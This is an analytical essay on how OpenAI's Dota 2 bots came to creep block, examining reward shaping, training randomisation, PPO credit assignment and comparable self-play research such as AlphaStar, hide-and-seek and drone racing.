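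In observed games, the sparse policy seemed to play less effectively at the beginning and had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. This would be expected if a game's result is a weak signal of how well its first minute was played. Creep blocking happens in that first minute, so a policy could beat the hand-written bot without ever learning it. These experiments establish that training on wins and losses is enough for competent play, but not whether it is enough to learn a good creep block.

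Removing the shaped reward left the designers' other choices in place. According to Berner and colleagues, the two five-hero runs otherwise had identical settings. The sparse policy still received the observations that engineers had selected and relied on scripts to buy its items.

### Practice under altered conditions

OpenAI also changed the game during training. Its first agent, in March 2017, could beat other bots but did badly against people. The team then randomised properties such as health, speed and starting level in the training games, and the agent began to beat humans. Later, when one test player was consistently beating the 1v1 bot, OpenAI increased the randomisation and the player started to lose. These are before-and-after accounts, and the bot was also training in the meantime, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

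OpenAI Five's training kept these randomisations, so its heroes began games with slightly altered gold, armour, movement speed, strength and other attributes. Berner and colleagues wanted to expose the policy to a wide range of situations, partly to prepare it for unfamiliar human tactics and partly to keep it from settling too early on one way of playing.

The altered movement speeds may have helped with creep blocking, because players find it easier with slow heroes. In some training games, a policy that moved imprecisely would have had a slightly better chance of holding up its creeps. OpenAI did not test this, and the randomisation was not specific to blocking.

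OpenAI adjusted the training conditions much more specifically for Roshan, a powerful creature that belongs to neither team and waits in a fixed place on the map. The team that kills it receives the Aegis. Early in training, the bots were too weak to win this fight, and by the time they were strong enough, they had already learned to stay away. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health at random between zero and its normal value, so that in some games even a weak team could kill it and learn the value of doing so.

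The designers also gave every member of the team 5 points for gaining the Aegis, the same as for winning the game, though the time weighting reduced this reward as the game went on. The policy's inputs included Roshan's maximum health and whether it was certainly alive or dead. Nobody scripted the attack on Roshan, but the designers chose the target, made it easier to reach during training and gave a large reward for the Aegis. Creep blocking had no comparable support in OpenAI Five.

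OpenAI also tried to influence which part of the map the heroes used. At one stage, all five preferred to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came. This brought quick rewards but gave up the gold in the other lanes. The designers responded by assigning each hero at random to one or more lanes in every training game and penalising it for leaving them. The restriction ended at a randomly chosen moment in the game. The penalty was 0.15 points a second, so the total for seven seconds in the wrong lane was slightly larger than the separate penalty for dying.

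Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without lane assignments, the rule that looks most like coaching, and found that the assignments had provided little benefit to overall skill. They measured skill with TrueSkill, which could miss a change in playing style that did not affect results.

The lane assignments also did not stop OpenAI Five from moving as a group. When spectators asked in April 2019 about its habit of attacking with all five heroes, suchenzang replied in nadipity's session that the team had not explicitly encoded any of the strategies the bots discovered. The lane-assignment penalty supports this answer, since it pushed the heroes apart early in training games. The large team rewards for destroying towers may have led them to regroup.

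Finally, the training program randomly deleted items from the scripted item lists and inserted others. The standard lists were carefully made, so a team with altered lists was likely to be weaker. The changes could affect how a hero fought, but they contained no information about how to move in front of creeps.

Berner and colleagues report no experiments that remove the randomised hero properties, Roshan's altered health or the varied items one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

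### What the policy received as input

At every decision, each hero received about 16,000 numbers that OpenAI's engineers had selected from the state of the game. The bots could not respond to anything that had no effect on those numbers, and gaps in the selection affected how they played.

Shrapnel is a spell that makes projectiles rain down on an area. Human players can see the area, but for a time the bots' observations omitted it. OpenAI noticed that its heroes walked into Shrapnel and then learned to walk out again, because the input included their falling health. The policy could not tell where the danger was until the hero was hurt, though an observer might have attributed the behaviour to poor judgement.

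A similar omission involved Gyrocopter, a hero who fires a homing missile that opponents can shoot down. The bots could not attack the missile until engineers let them see it. nadipity gave this as an example of how the team sometimes took a long time to realise that its own engineering was preventing the bots from doing something. After the change, shooting at missiles would have looked like the bots' own discovery, although engineers had made it possible.

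The bots also did not use tangoes at first, which are cheap healing items that a hero uses by eating a tree. The team had left them out partly because the early observations did not include all the trees. The bots later trained with tangoes for about a month, until the rollback before the match against OG.

Extra information can work in the other direction and make a behaviour easier to learn. For creep blocking, the final system's input contained most of what a player would want:

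- the position, direction and movement speed of each observed creep;
- the distance and direction from the hero to each creep;
- the time until the next wave sets out;
- a small map of the surrounding ground, with the parts that units cannot cross.

These inputs are general facts about the game, and the engineers supplied similar ones for nearly every unit. None of them indicated whether a wave was late or which step would keep a creep from getting past. The policy could learn to block from these observations, but it had to learn through training that blocking was useful.

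Berner and colleagues also chose how quickly the policy could act on this information. They gave OpenAI Five new observations every fourth frame, partly to save computing power and partly to bring its reactions closer to a human's. It reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average. Creep blocking depends on repeated small corrections, so fresh and exact positions give the bots a considerable advantage over a person with a mouse, but they help more with carrying out the block than with discovering it.

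### Human games as a separate source

Human data can supply a manoeuvre much more directly than any of these conditions. A policy trained to predict what good players do next will learn to block creeps if those players do, whether or not blocking earns it any reward.

Berner and colleagues state that OpenAI Five used data from human games only to choose the extra items that the training program inserted into a hero's list. The program drew these from the items people usually buy for that hero. The purchasing statistics could make the training games more realistic, but they contained no record of players' movements, so the policy could not have learned to block from them. Brockman said that the separate creep-block model of 2017 began by copying replays, but he was describing the older 1v1 bot.

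The bots did not learn from their human opponents either. David Farhi, a developer whose answers nadipity passed on, said OpenAI had frozen the policy before the public games of April 2019. He added that those games had so far produced less data than about one minute of training, so including them would have made little difference.

DeepMind took a different approach with AlphaStar, its system for the strategy game StarCraft II. Its paper *AlphaStar* (2019) says there was "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies in such a complex game without some prior knowledge. An agent has up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won.

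Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, use flying units to illustrate why new strategies are hard to discover. If a policy that fights well on the ground starts to build aircraft without knowing how to use them, it plays worse at first, so training discourages the attempt. It would have to perform a long and precise series of actions by chance before aircraft improved its play.

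DeepMind used human games to get past this obstacle. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, which made it better than about 84% of ranked players. It then improved by reinforcement learning against other versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. During this stage, the training program penalised the policy for departing from the probabilities it had learned from people. It also often gave extra rewards for following the sequence of buildings and units from a random human game.

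Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use of human data contributed. They rated the resulting agents on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus guidance from human build sequences | 1,540 |

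On the same scale, the weakest of the game's built-in bots scored 418 and one called Elite scored 603. Without human data, then, AlphaStar's method produced an agent far below even the weakest built-in bot. Starting from imitation was also not enough by itself. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation, and repeatedly drawing the policy back towards human play added another 380.

The experiment used only one map, one match-up between the game's three races and a limited amount of training, so a longer run without human data might have done better. The test opponents had also started by imitating human play, so the ratings measure success against broadly human strategies. These limitations are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 1,400 points.

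AlphaStar's result does not imply that OpenAI Five also depended on human games. Without human data, the StarCraft agent could learn only from the results of games, whereas OpenAI Five had a detailed shaped reward that rose for a last hit and fell for an injury within seconds. Both teams used human knowledge to make learning feasible, but DeepMind took it from recordings of human play and OpenAI mostly from its developers' opinions about what is worth having in the game.

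If AlphaStar performed a trick that StarCraft players already knew, the recordings would be the first source to check, because they could contain the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI Five's reward table contains no sequences of actions. It could make the results of a creep block valuable, but the steps and stops had to come from another source.

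## How self-play can produce a behaviour that nobody specified

A bot with no script for creep blocking and no recordings of people doing it first blocks creeps by chance. OpenAI said that in OpenAI Five's earliest training games, the heroes walked aimlessly around the map. A hero that wanders along a lane will sometimes get in the way of its own creeps. If slightly better results than usual tend to follow, training can turn this accident into a habit.

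### From accident to habit

"Better than usual" has an exact meaning here. Alongside the policy, the training program learns a value function, V(s), which estimates how much discounted reward will follow from a state s of the game. The advantage of an action is the difference between what followed and that estimate:

A = G − V(s)

Here G is the discounted sum of the rewards from that moment on. Suppose the value function predicts 3.0 at the start of a game, and a hero that happened to hold up its creeps collects 3.4. Its opening steps then have an advantage of about 0.4, including steps that had nothing to do with the creeps. One game isn't enough to tell which steps helped. Over many thousands of games, the irrelevant steps occur in good and bad games alike, so their advantages average out near zero, while the steps that delayed the creeps keep a small positive average.

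The program then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. OpenAI's bots used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can go. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, give the quantity that it maximises:

L = average of min( ℓA, clip(ℓ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

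In this formula, ℓ is the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the game. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and OpenAI Five used an ε of 0.2. If the old policy stepped left 10% of the time in some situation, and the step had a positive advantage, raising the probability above 12% does not further increase the objective for those games. A chance action therefore becomes a habit only if it continues to have a positive advantage in later games.

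The policy also has to keep varying its actions by chance. If it settled early on one way of walking down the lane, it would never try the variations from which a creep block could develop. OpenAI therefore added an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probabilities over several actions. In small training runs, Berner and colleagues found that a weight of 0.01 worked best. Much higher weights made the actions too random, and a weight of zero slowed learning without stopping it.

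As blocks become common, the value function's predictions start to include their benefit. An average block then has an advantage near zero, a failed one has a negative advantage, and only unusually good blocking becomes more probable. The opponent runs the same policy, so it has started blocking too. Equal delays cancel out, and neither side gains. But a hero that stops blocking now does worse than its opponent, so training preserves the behaviour even after the original benefit has disappeared.

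OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against earlier ones. Berner and colleagues included the old versions to avoid "strategy collapse", in which a policy needs only a few tactics to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle anything else. The program gave every old version a score and chose high-scoring versions more often. An old version's score fell whenever the current policy beat it, so the program gradually stopped choosing opponents that had become too easy. Blocking would still have given the current policy an advantage against old versions that had not yet learned to do it.

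Self-play teaches creep blocking less directly than fighting, because the opponent is out of reach during the block. OpenAI gave this as its reason for training the 1v1 bot's block separately. A good block helps the bot against its opponent only later, in the fight that follows. That benefit was apparently enough for the 2v2 model to learn blocking without a reward for it.

### A payoff that arrives a minute later

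The following example is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that a block earns a hero two extra last hits, worth about 0.4 each, and that they come 60 seconds after one particular step in front of the creeps. OpenAI Five made a decision every 4/30 of a second, so 450 decisions separate the step from its reward. Leaving aside OpenAI's other adjustments to the reward, the discounted value at the moment of the step is

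0.8 × γ⁴⁵⁰

During the training run that it described in June 2018, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997.

| γ | Time for a reward to lose half its value | Value of the two last hits at the moment of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 46 seconds | 0.32 |
| 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 0.70 |

Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected such long delays to require fundamentally new methods. In the paper that introduced PPO, the longest half-life was half a second. At that setting, the two last hits would be worth less than 10⁻³⁶ when discounted back to the step, so training could never have connected the step to the last hits.

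With OpenAI's settings, the delay alone would not prevent a bot from learning creep blocking, since even the lower γ preserves about 40% of the reward. Noise is a bigger difficulty. During the same minute the hero may die, losing 1 point, or win a fight by luck, and either event can outweigh the contribution of one step. Detecting such a small average difference takes a very large number of games, and OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota a day. Raising γ keeps more of the delayed reward but also gives more weight to unrelated events later in the game. Berner and colleagues found that a trained policy won more often when they resumed its training with horizons of up to 6 to 12 minutes, though each increase helped less than the last. They tested only a policy that was already skilled, so a beginner might not benefit in the same way.

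The training program also never saw the whole delay at once. It processed games in segments of 256 decisions, or 34 seconds, so a last hit that came a minute after the step fell into a different segment. To pass credit across the gap, OpenAI's method relied on the value function. It computed how far each moment turned out better or worse than expected,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and then estimated the advantage by adding up these surprises with shrinking weights:

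Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and λ (lambda) was 0.95. A surprise 12 seconds after an action has a weight of less than 1%, so the last hits themselves contribute almost nothing to the estimated advantage of a step taken a minute earlier.

The bot therefore has to learn the manoeuvre backwards, starting with its payoff. The value function must first assign a higher value to fighting near the hero's own tower, which tends to bring more last hits. It then rates a state with late creeps above one with creeps on time, and a step that delays them has a positive advantage almost immediately. The order matters because a policy that cannot yet take last hits gains little from a better place to take them. OpenAI did not publish the value estimates during a block, which could have confirmed this sequence.

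### Baiting and its counter

On 9 August 2017, shortly before the match with Arteezy, OpenAI's newest 1v1 bot took damage that seemed needless. OpenAI concluded that the bot had learned in self-play to bait other bots into attacking too aggressively by losing health in the first wave. The reward included health, so taking damage immediately lowered it. For training to favour this behaviour, the bot must usually have more than made up the loss in the fight that followed.

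While Monday's bot played the first wave in its place, the new bot continued self-play and learned to counter the bait. Once its copies stopped attacking recklessly, a hero that gave up health to bait them gained nothing, so the same update that had strengthened baiting would now weaken it.

OpenAI based its explanation on the developers' reading of the games and published no measurements. A temporary fault in training could have produced similar damage, but the behaviour disappeared quickly under further self-play, which fits the explanation well. The behaviour also illustrates a risk of self-play, because a bot that learns to bait copies of itself loses health for nothing against a person who ignores the bait.

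OpenAI reported that the professional player Sumail pointed out another learned behaviour after playing the bot on 10 August. The bot had learned to cast razes, Shadow Fiend's attack spells, from where its opponent could not see it. A spell cast out of sight does not charge the opponent's magic wand, a rule the developers had not known. They had added the early wand to the training games three days before, which would have made the rule matter more. Hiding may also have helped the bot in other ways, but the developers could not have written a reward for exploiting a rule they did not know.

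*Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams* (Deka and Sycara, 2020) describes a similar exchange in a much simpler game. Five guards defended a fort against five attackers, and each agent, a character controlled by a policy, could fire a laser. The guards first learned to fire continuously in front of the fort, so the attackers learned to slip in from the sides, and the guards spread out in response. Most of the attackers then began to advance on the right while one waited on the left for the guards to be occupied. The guards eventually countered this too, by covering a wider area. Training took one or two days on an ordinary laptop, so this kind of exchange does not require computing power like OpenAI's.

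### Simulated wrestling and penalty kicks

Pachocki and Sidor, who worked on the 1v1 bot, also took part in the 2017 experiments that Bansal and colleagues ran with simulated bodies. They used a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid with 17 powered joints, and had them compete in four contests:

- Run to Goal: each agent tries to reach the opposite side first.
- You Shall Not Pass: one agent tries to cross and the other to stop it.
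- Sumo: each agent tries to knock the other down or push it out of a ring.
- Kick and Defend: one agent takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal.

The basic reward was 1,000 points for winning and −1,000 for losing, but some contests changed this. A blocker that stopped its opponent but ended the game on the ground received 0. A successful goalkeeper earned 500 more for touching the ball and another 500 for staying upright. The researchers added these bonuses because they made the goalkeeper's movements look more realistic.

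An agent that cannot stand will never win by accident, so the researchers started with a detailed reward for basic skills such as standing and moving forward. They then phased it out:

rₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)R

In this formula, sₜ is the detailed reward, R is the reward for the result, given only at the end, and α falls from 1 to 0. The detailed reward applied for only about 10 to 15% of training in a typical run.

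The agents developed a range of tactics. A humanoid blocker raised its arm, and its opponent learned to duck under it. A sumo wrestler stepped aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged. A kicker moved quickly left and right near the ball, which the researchers interpreted as a feint. Training runs that differed only in their random starting point produced different tactics.

Run to Goal is better evidence than You Shall Not Pass that self-play can produce blocking. In You Shall Not Pass, the reward was for stopping the opponent, so the aim of blocking was specified even though the raised arm was emergent. In Run to Goal, which is closer to Dota, agents earned points only for arriving first, yet the ants learned to block each other as well as run.

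Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the detailed reward had produced the skills. They kept it throughout training for one group of agents, phased it out for another, and matched the two groups against each other. The second group won clearly in sumo and penalty kicks, over sets of 800 games. Sumo wrestlers that kept the detailed reward learned mainly to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and goalkeepers learned to stay upright without defending. But agents needed the detailed reward at the beginning, because without it they could not explore well enough to learn from the results. In these contests, competition produced the tactics only after the designers had rewarded the basic movements.

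The choice of opponents also mattered. Among humanoid wrestlers, policies trained only against the latest opponent won an average of 25% of their games against the other groups. Those trained against opponents from the most recent half of training won 63%, and those trained against opponents from the whole of training won 35%. For ants, using opponents from the whole of training worked best, with a 50% win rate. Bansal and colleagues suggested that this is because an untrained ant is still an obstacle in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over. The results support OpenAI Five's use of old opponents, but not the specific share of 20%.

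A skill that a humanoid learned in the sumo experiment also helped it stay upright in simulated wind, which it had never encountered in training. Under the weakest of five wind forces, it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. Under the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95 steps.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a longer sequence of strategies and counter-strategies. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could push objects and lock them in place. At each moment, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither side scored during the first 40%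 of each game, when the seekers could not move and the hiders could prepare. The agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

| Games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them before building |
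| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked up the ramps, but the seekers then learned to ride boxes. They could do this because the simulation let agents propel themselves even when they were off the ground, and a box moved with the agent holding it. The researchers had not noticed that this made box riding possible. In a variant with food to protect, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation period and walled them in. The researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

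Designers still strongly influenced the outcome. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that an early version of the play area had no boundaries, and the hiders won every time by picking up a wall and running away behind it for ever. Agents built shelters and used ramps only after the researchers prevented this. In the published version, agents lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area. When the researchers removed the walls, four stages appeared instead of six, and in one-against-one games only two. They also gave the value function, though not the policy, access to everything in the simulation. Without this, agents trained with the same amount of computing never progressed beyond using ramps.

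The researchers then tested whether the agents had learned skills they could use elsewhere. They retrained hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks and compared them with untrained networks and with agents previously trained on a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

| Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Find and lock boxes in a hidden order | Slightly better than both |
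| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the agents trained on unfamiliar states |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained networks, but slightly slower to learn |

The last result is surprising because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game for further training to reuse them easily. The tests give little evidence that a hider that builds a fort has a general ability to build. Similarly, a bot that blocks creeps well at the start of a game may not have learned anything general about obstruction.

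### Newer evidence

A closer parallel to creep blocking comes from drone racing. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two simulated drones against each other. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it from behind and 50 for completing a lap in the lead, with small penalties for crashes and abrupt turns. It earned nothing for blocking or for speed itself.

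The researchers also trained a drone with the same race reward but no opponent, and others with a continuous reward for progress towards the next gate. On the harder of two tracks, which had obstacles, no drone trained alone completed any of its 50 three-lap runs, whichever reward it had. The drones trained with the race reward and a rival won an average of 91% of their simulated races against the other types. Since one comparison group differed only in having no opponent, competition must account for much of the improvement.

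Pasumarti and colleagues have weaker evidence for blocking. In a race with real drones, the leader took a wide path into a gate, and the drone behind swung outwards and hit the frame. They contrasted this with the safer path that a drone took when its opponent had already crashed. The comparison suggests that the leader was responding to its rival, but they did not report how often drones made such manoeuvres or whether doing so raised their chance of winning.

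*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports superhuman play in an online strategy game from a reward based only on winning or losing, although games lasted about 730 turns on average. In a smaller comparison, an agent trained with a shaped reward led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training, but by only 90 after 48. This suggests that shaping can matter more for how soon a policy learns than for what it can eventually learn. However, an earlier study of the same game found that self-play without shaping settled on an overaggressive strategy. Dota games also involve far more decisions, so the 2026 result does not carry over directly.

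*Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes feints and sidesteps by another self-play agent, including movements "not seen even by the top players". The authors based this comparison on their own judgement of replays, not on a systematic search of human games.

In *AgentGarten* (October 2026), Chi, Miao and colleagues returned to hide-and-seek with agents built on a pretrained model. These agents saw the game as images, wrote short programs to act, and kept notes on what had worked. With five games in each round, the hiders built a shelter by the fourth round and the seekers used a ramp by the tenth. The researchers stress that this is not a direct comparison of learning speed, because pretraining had already given their agents general knowledge of objects and tools, whereas the 2019 agents started from random settings. The two systems developed similar behaviour in different ways,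 so a video of a seeker climbing a ramp would not show which system produced it.

### What the copies never do

At an event during The International, Dota's world championship, OpenAI invited players to beat the 1v1 bot any way they could. They played more than 1,000 games, and their successful methods fell into three groups.

The most revealing tactic was creep pulling. A player went between the bot's second and third towers and attracted the bot's creeps as soon as they appeared, so they chased the player instead of walking down the lane. By repeating this, the player could lead dozens of creeps around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell through attrition. Other players bought two items that made them faster than the bot and used the speed to get an early kill. A few very skilled players won by landing several razes in quick succession at the start.

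Self-play made the bot strong, but it also caused the bot, which Sumail had called unbeatable, to fail against creep pulling. PPO averages over the situations that occur in the training games, so a situation affects the policy in proportion to how often it comes up. The bot trains against copies of itself, so it does not learn to defend against tactics it never uses. If no copy ever pulls creeps, no copy ever has to respond, and the policy's behaviour in that situation is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere.

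Chance could in principle have introduced either creep blocking or creep pulling, but a partial attempt at blocking is more useful. A hero that delays its creeps by half a second gains a little, whereas one that walks past the enemy tower and pulls a single wave misses last hits, risks dying and may gain nothing until it has repeated the pull several times. Berner and colleagues argue more generally that a policy is less likely to discover a behaviour when the reward requires a longer exact sequence of actions and any deviation does more harm. Self-play is therefore much better at finding manoeuvres that can be improved in small steps.

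OpenAI expected to fix the 1v1 weaknesses as it had fixed the early magic wand problem, by adding the missing situations to training. For the five-hero game, it wanted a system that could cope with situations it had never seen. OpenAI Five came closer to this. It lost only 42 of its 7,257 public games in April 2019, to 29 different teams. But opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, so not all of its wins were full tests.

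Self-play can also make a policy worse without any obvious sign. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) reports an experiment in which two agents trained together in a simple competitive game. One of them beat a randomly acting opponent 73.5% of the time after 8,000 games, but only 21.6% of the time after 12,000. Meanwhile, its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50%, because both agents were adapting to each other's habits and getting worse against other opponents.

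OpenAI watched for such declines by rating its bots against a fixed group of 83 reference opponents. Most of these came from OpenAI Five's own training history, so the ratings could show that a policy had forgotten something but were much less likely to show a weakness that every version shared. They did show one harmful habit in a second system, which OpenAI trained from scratch in 2019. The system's rating fell as it began to use an item called Divine Rapier, and training recovered when the developers banned the item. Berner and colleagues suspected that the original OpenAI Five had avoided this problem because it received the item later, when its heroes already shared all their rewards.

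Unfamiliar opponents can cause trouble even when they are weak. In the real-world drone races, one type of drone coped badly with the move from simulation and usually lost. Yet the drone that had trained against a rival, with the race reward, managed only draws in its three races against this weaker type. It crashed in all three, twice when it had a clear lead. Pasumarti and colleagues attributed the crashes to opponent behaviour that the drone had not met in training.

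A common remedy is to widen the pool of opponents. Bansal and colleagues trained three policies together and found that the best of them clearly beat the best of three separately trained policies in sumo between humanoids, but not between ants. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes keeping past opponents in the pool and selecting the more challenging ones more often, a method AlphaStar also used. Such pools can only supply situations that one of their policies has produced, which is why the early magic wand entered the 1v1 bot's training only after Pajkatt had used it to win.

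## The record on creep blocking, 2017 to 2019

OpenAI reported that two of its bots blocked creeps. It trained part of the August 2017 1v1 bot with a reward for blocking. OpenAI said a 2v2 model later learned to block without such a reward. Nearly all the evidence comes from a few sentences in OpenAI's posts and two recollections by Brockman, which do not fully agree.

### The 1v1 bot's creep-block model

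On 16 August 2017, five days after announcing a bot that had learned "from scratch", OpenAI disclosed that it had "separately trained the initial creep block using traditional RL [reinforcement learning] techniques". OpenAI said it did this because the block "happens before the opponent appears". In June 2018, it added that this training had used a "creep block" reward.

OpenAI did not publish the formula for this reward, so it is unclear how much of the technique the designers specified. The model had to learn the footwork if they rewarded each second of delay, but they had already described part of it if they rewarded staying directly in front of the leading creep. In both cases the reward would arrive during the block, so the model would not have to connect a side-step with last hits a minute later. It also would not have to learn that blocking was worthwhile, because the designers had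 already decided that.

OpenAI's developers probably also decided when the bot would block. A separate model handled the opening, so the system must have had a rule for passing control afterwards to the main policy, which fought the opponent. OpenAI did not describe this rule, but Brockman told Y Combinator that the team already had code for "something similar" when it joined two bots together on 9 August. The main policy may never have had to choose between blocking and doing something else.

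The 1v1 bot's block was therefore learned but not emergent, because the bot did not discover it through self-play. Nobody reported writing out the steps and stops, so it was not scripted.

The only published measurement related to creep blocking is a one-point rise in TrueSkill after the team updated the creep-block model. If a point meant the same as on OpenAI Five's later scale, the updated bot would have won about 54% of its games against the previous one. This compares two versions of the model, so it does not show how much the bot gained from blocking at all.

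### Copied from people, then retrained

In a November 2017 interview with Y Combinator, Brockman said he had spent about a month on behavioural cloning, which trains a bot to imitate human play. One of the first signs of progress was a bot that ran to the middle of the map and tried to block creeps that were not there, "zig zagging back and forth". Brockman explained that cloned bots learn to imitate actions without the intent behind them.

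He eventually got the network to block creeps reliably and passed it to a colleague, who improved it with reinforcement learning. Brockman called the result "the best creep block that anyone has seen". On this account, the model learned its basic movements from human players and learned to use them on actual creeps through reinforcement learning.

Brockman later gave a slightly different ending in *How I became a machine learning practitioner*. He dated his cloning work to July 2017 and named the colleague as Jie Tang. He wrote that his code "made it into the bot", but that Tang soon found a way to get better results without it.

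Neither account shows which version played the professionals between 7 and 11 August. The update after the Arteezy match could have been the switch to Tang's new version, but OpenAI did not explain what it had changed. In November, Brockman still described the cloned network as the source of the bot's creep block. Either Tang replaced it after that, or Brockman left the replacement out of his story, which he had just apologised for making too long.

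In August 2017 OpenAI denied using imitation learning, and in June 2018 it denied starting from human replays. Both denials may be true of the main policy, but unless Brockman misremembered, they are wrong about the creep block in at least one version of the bot. The classification does not depend on whether the model started from human replays, because OpenAI rewarded blocking directly in either case.

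Elsewhere in the interview, the host asked whether the bot had ever been creative in an unexpected way. Sidor recalled professionals praising an early version for a skill that the developers had never heard of. The skill appears in the transcript as "crippling", which is probably a mishearing, perhaps of "creep pulling". If Sidor said "creep blocking", an early 1v1 bot may have learned the manoeuvre before OpenAI trained it deliberately, but the wording is too uncertain to support that conclusion.

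### The 2v2 model

OpenAI reported the other case on 25 June 2018, in a list of surprising findings, under the heading "Creep blocking can be learned from scratch." A team member had left a 2v2 model training while he went on holiday, to see how much it would improve with more time. OpenAI wrote that the model learned to creep block "without any special guidance or reward", and linked to a clip.

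If this account is complete, the 2v2 model's block was emergent, since it was neither programmed nor specifically rewarded. The word "special" presumably rules out only a reward for blocking itself, because OpenAI was contrasting this model with the 1v1 bot, which had a creep-block reward. The 2v2 model could still have received a shaped reward for last hits, gold and health.

Some circumstances make the report more credible. The developer was not trying to produce a creep block, so he had no reason to adjust the training until one appeared. OpenAI also disclosed in the same item that the 1v1 bot had been rewarded for creep blocking, although this made the earlier bot look less impressive. Whoever wrote it clearly understood the difference between rewarding a manoeuvre and finding that a bot had learned it without that reward.

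But because nobody had planned an experiment on creep blocking, OpenAI published very little about what happened:

| Detail | 1v1 creep-block model | 2v2 model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for blocking | Yes, but no formula published | None, according to OpenAI |
| Other rewards | Not published | Not published |
| Starting parameters | Cloned from human play in one version | Not published |
| Heroes and lanes | Shadow Fiend, middle lane | Not published |
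| Length of training | Not published | Not published |
| Number of runs | Not published | One reported |
| Evidence of the block's quality | One TrueSkill point from an update | One clip |

One run is enough to support the heading's claim that creep blocking *can* be learned in this way, but it doesn't show whether most runs would produce the same behaviour.

The developer apparently noticed the block only after the additional training. This fits the idea that a policy learns to take last hits before it learns to block. But he may not have looked for blocking earlier, and OpenAI published no checkpoints from before the holiday.

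### Summaries that blur the two cases

In the same June 2018 post, OpenAI wrote that OpenAI Five and the 1v1 bot both learned "entirely from self-play", starting from random parameters. Later in the post, it described the creep-block reward. These statements are compatible only if "1v1 bot" means the main policy and excludes the model that played the opening. A reader who saw only the first statement could reasonably conclude that the 1v1 bot had discovered creep blocking by playing against itself.

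The phrase "from scratch" causes a similar problem. OpenAI used it in August 2017 for a bot whose creep block had been trained separately, and later for the 2v2 model. The phrase suggests that the 2v2 model started with random parameters, but the 2017 use shows that OpenAI did not always apply it to every part of a system.

The Register introduced a different confusion by reporting that "the new bots" had learned to creep block on their own. Its article was about the five-hero system, whereas OpenAI had attributed the discovery to a 2v2 model. The Register had spoken to Brockman and to Brooke Chan, another member of the team, so its claim may rest on information OpenAI hadn't published. But the article follows the claim with a quotation from Chan about another strategy, in which the bots gave up some of their own territory to take some of their opponents'.

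OpenAI's description of OpenAI Five at that time doesn't mention creep blocking. It mentions heroes that tried to steal bounty runes (pickups that give a team gold), collected gold near their outer towers and moved between lanes. It also describes the system as weak at last hits. The commentator Blitz judged its last-hitting to be about as good as the median player's. A bot that often missed last hits had less to gain from learning to block. The five-hero bots may have blocked creeps anyway, but The Register's sentence is poor evidence that they did.

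### Other explanations for the 2v2 model's block

A shaped reward probably contributed to creep blocking. *Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018), by the developer David Farhi, contains the most relevant published table, which lists OpenAI Five's rewards in the summer of 2018. The table has no entry for creep blocking, and Farhi wrote that the team wanted to encourage useful behaviour without "over-crafting the reward to our own expectations".

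The table does favour last hits, adding 0.16 points for each one on top of the rewards for the gold and experience. OpenAI's final table subtracts 0.16, so either the team later reversed the weight or one of the tables has the wrong sign. Farhi did not say that the 2v2 model used the same rewards. If it did, it had a strong incentive to fight where last hits were easier, which would have helped it to discover blocking. The block would still be emergent, but OpenAI could not claim that the model had learned it from winning and losing alone.

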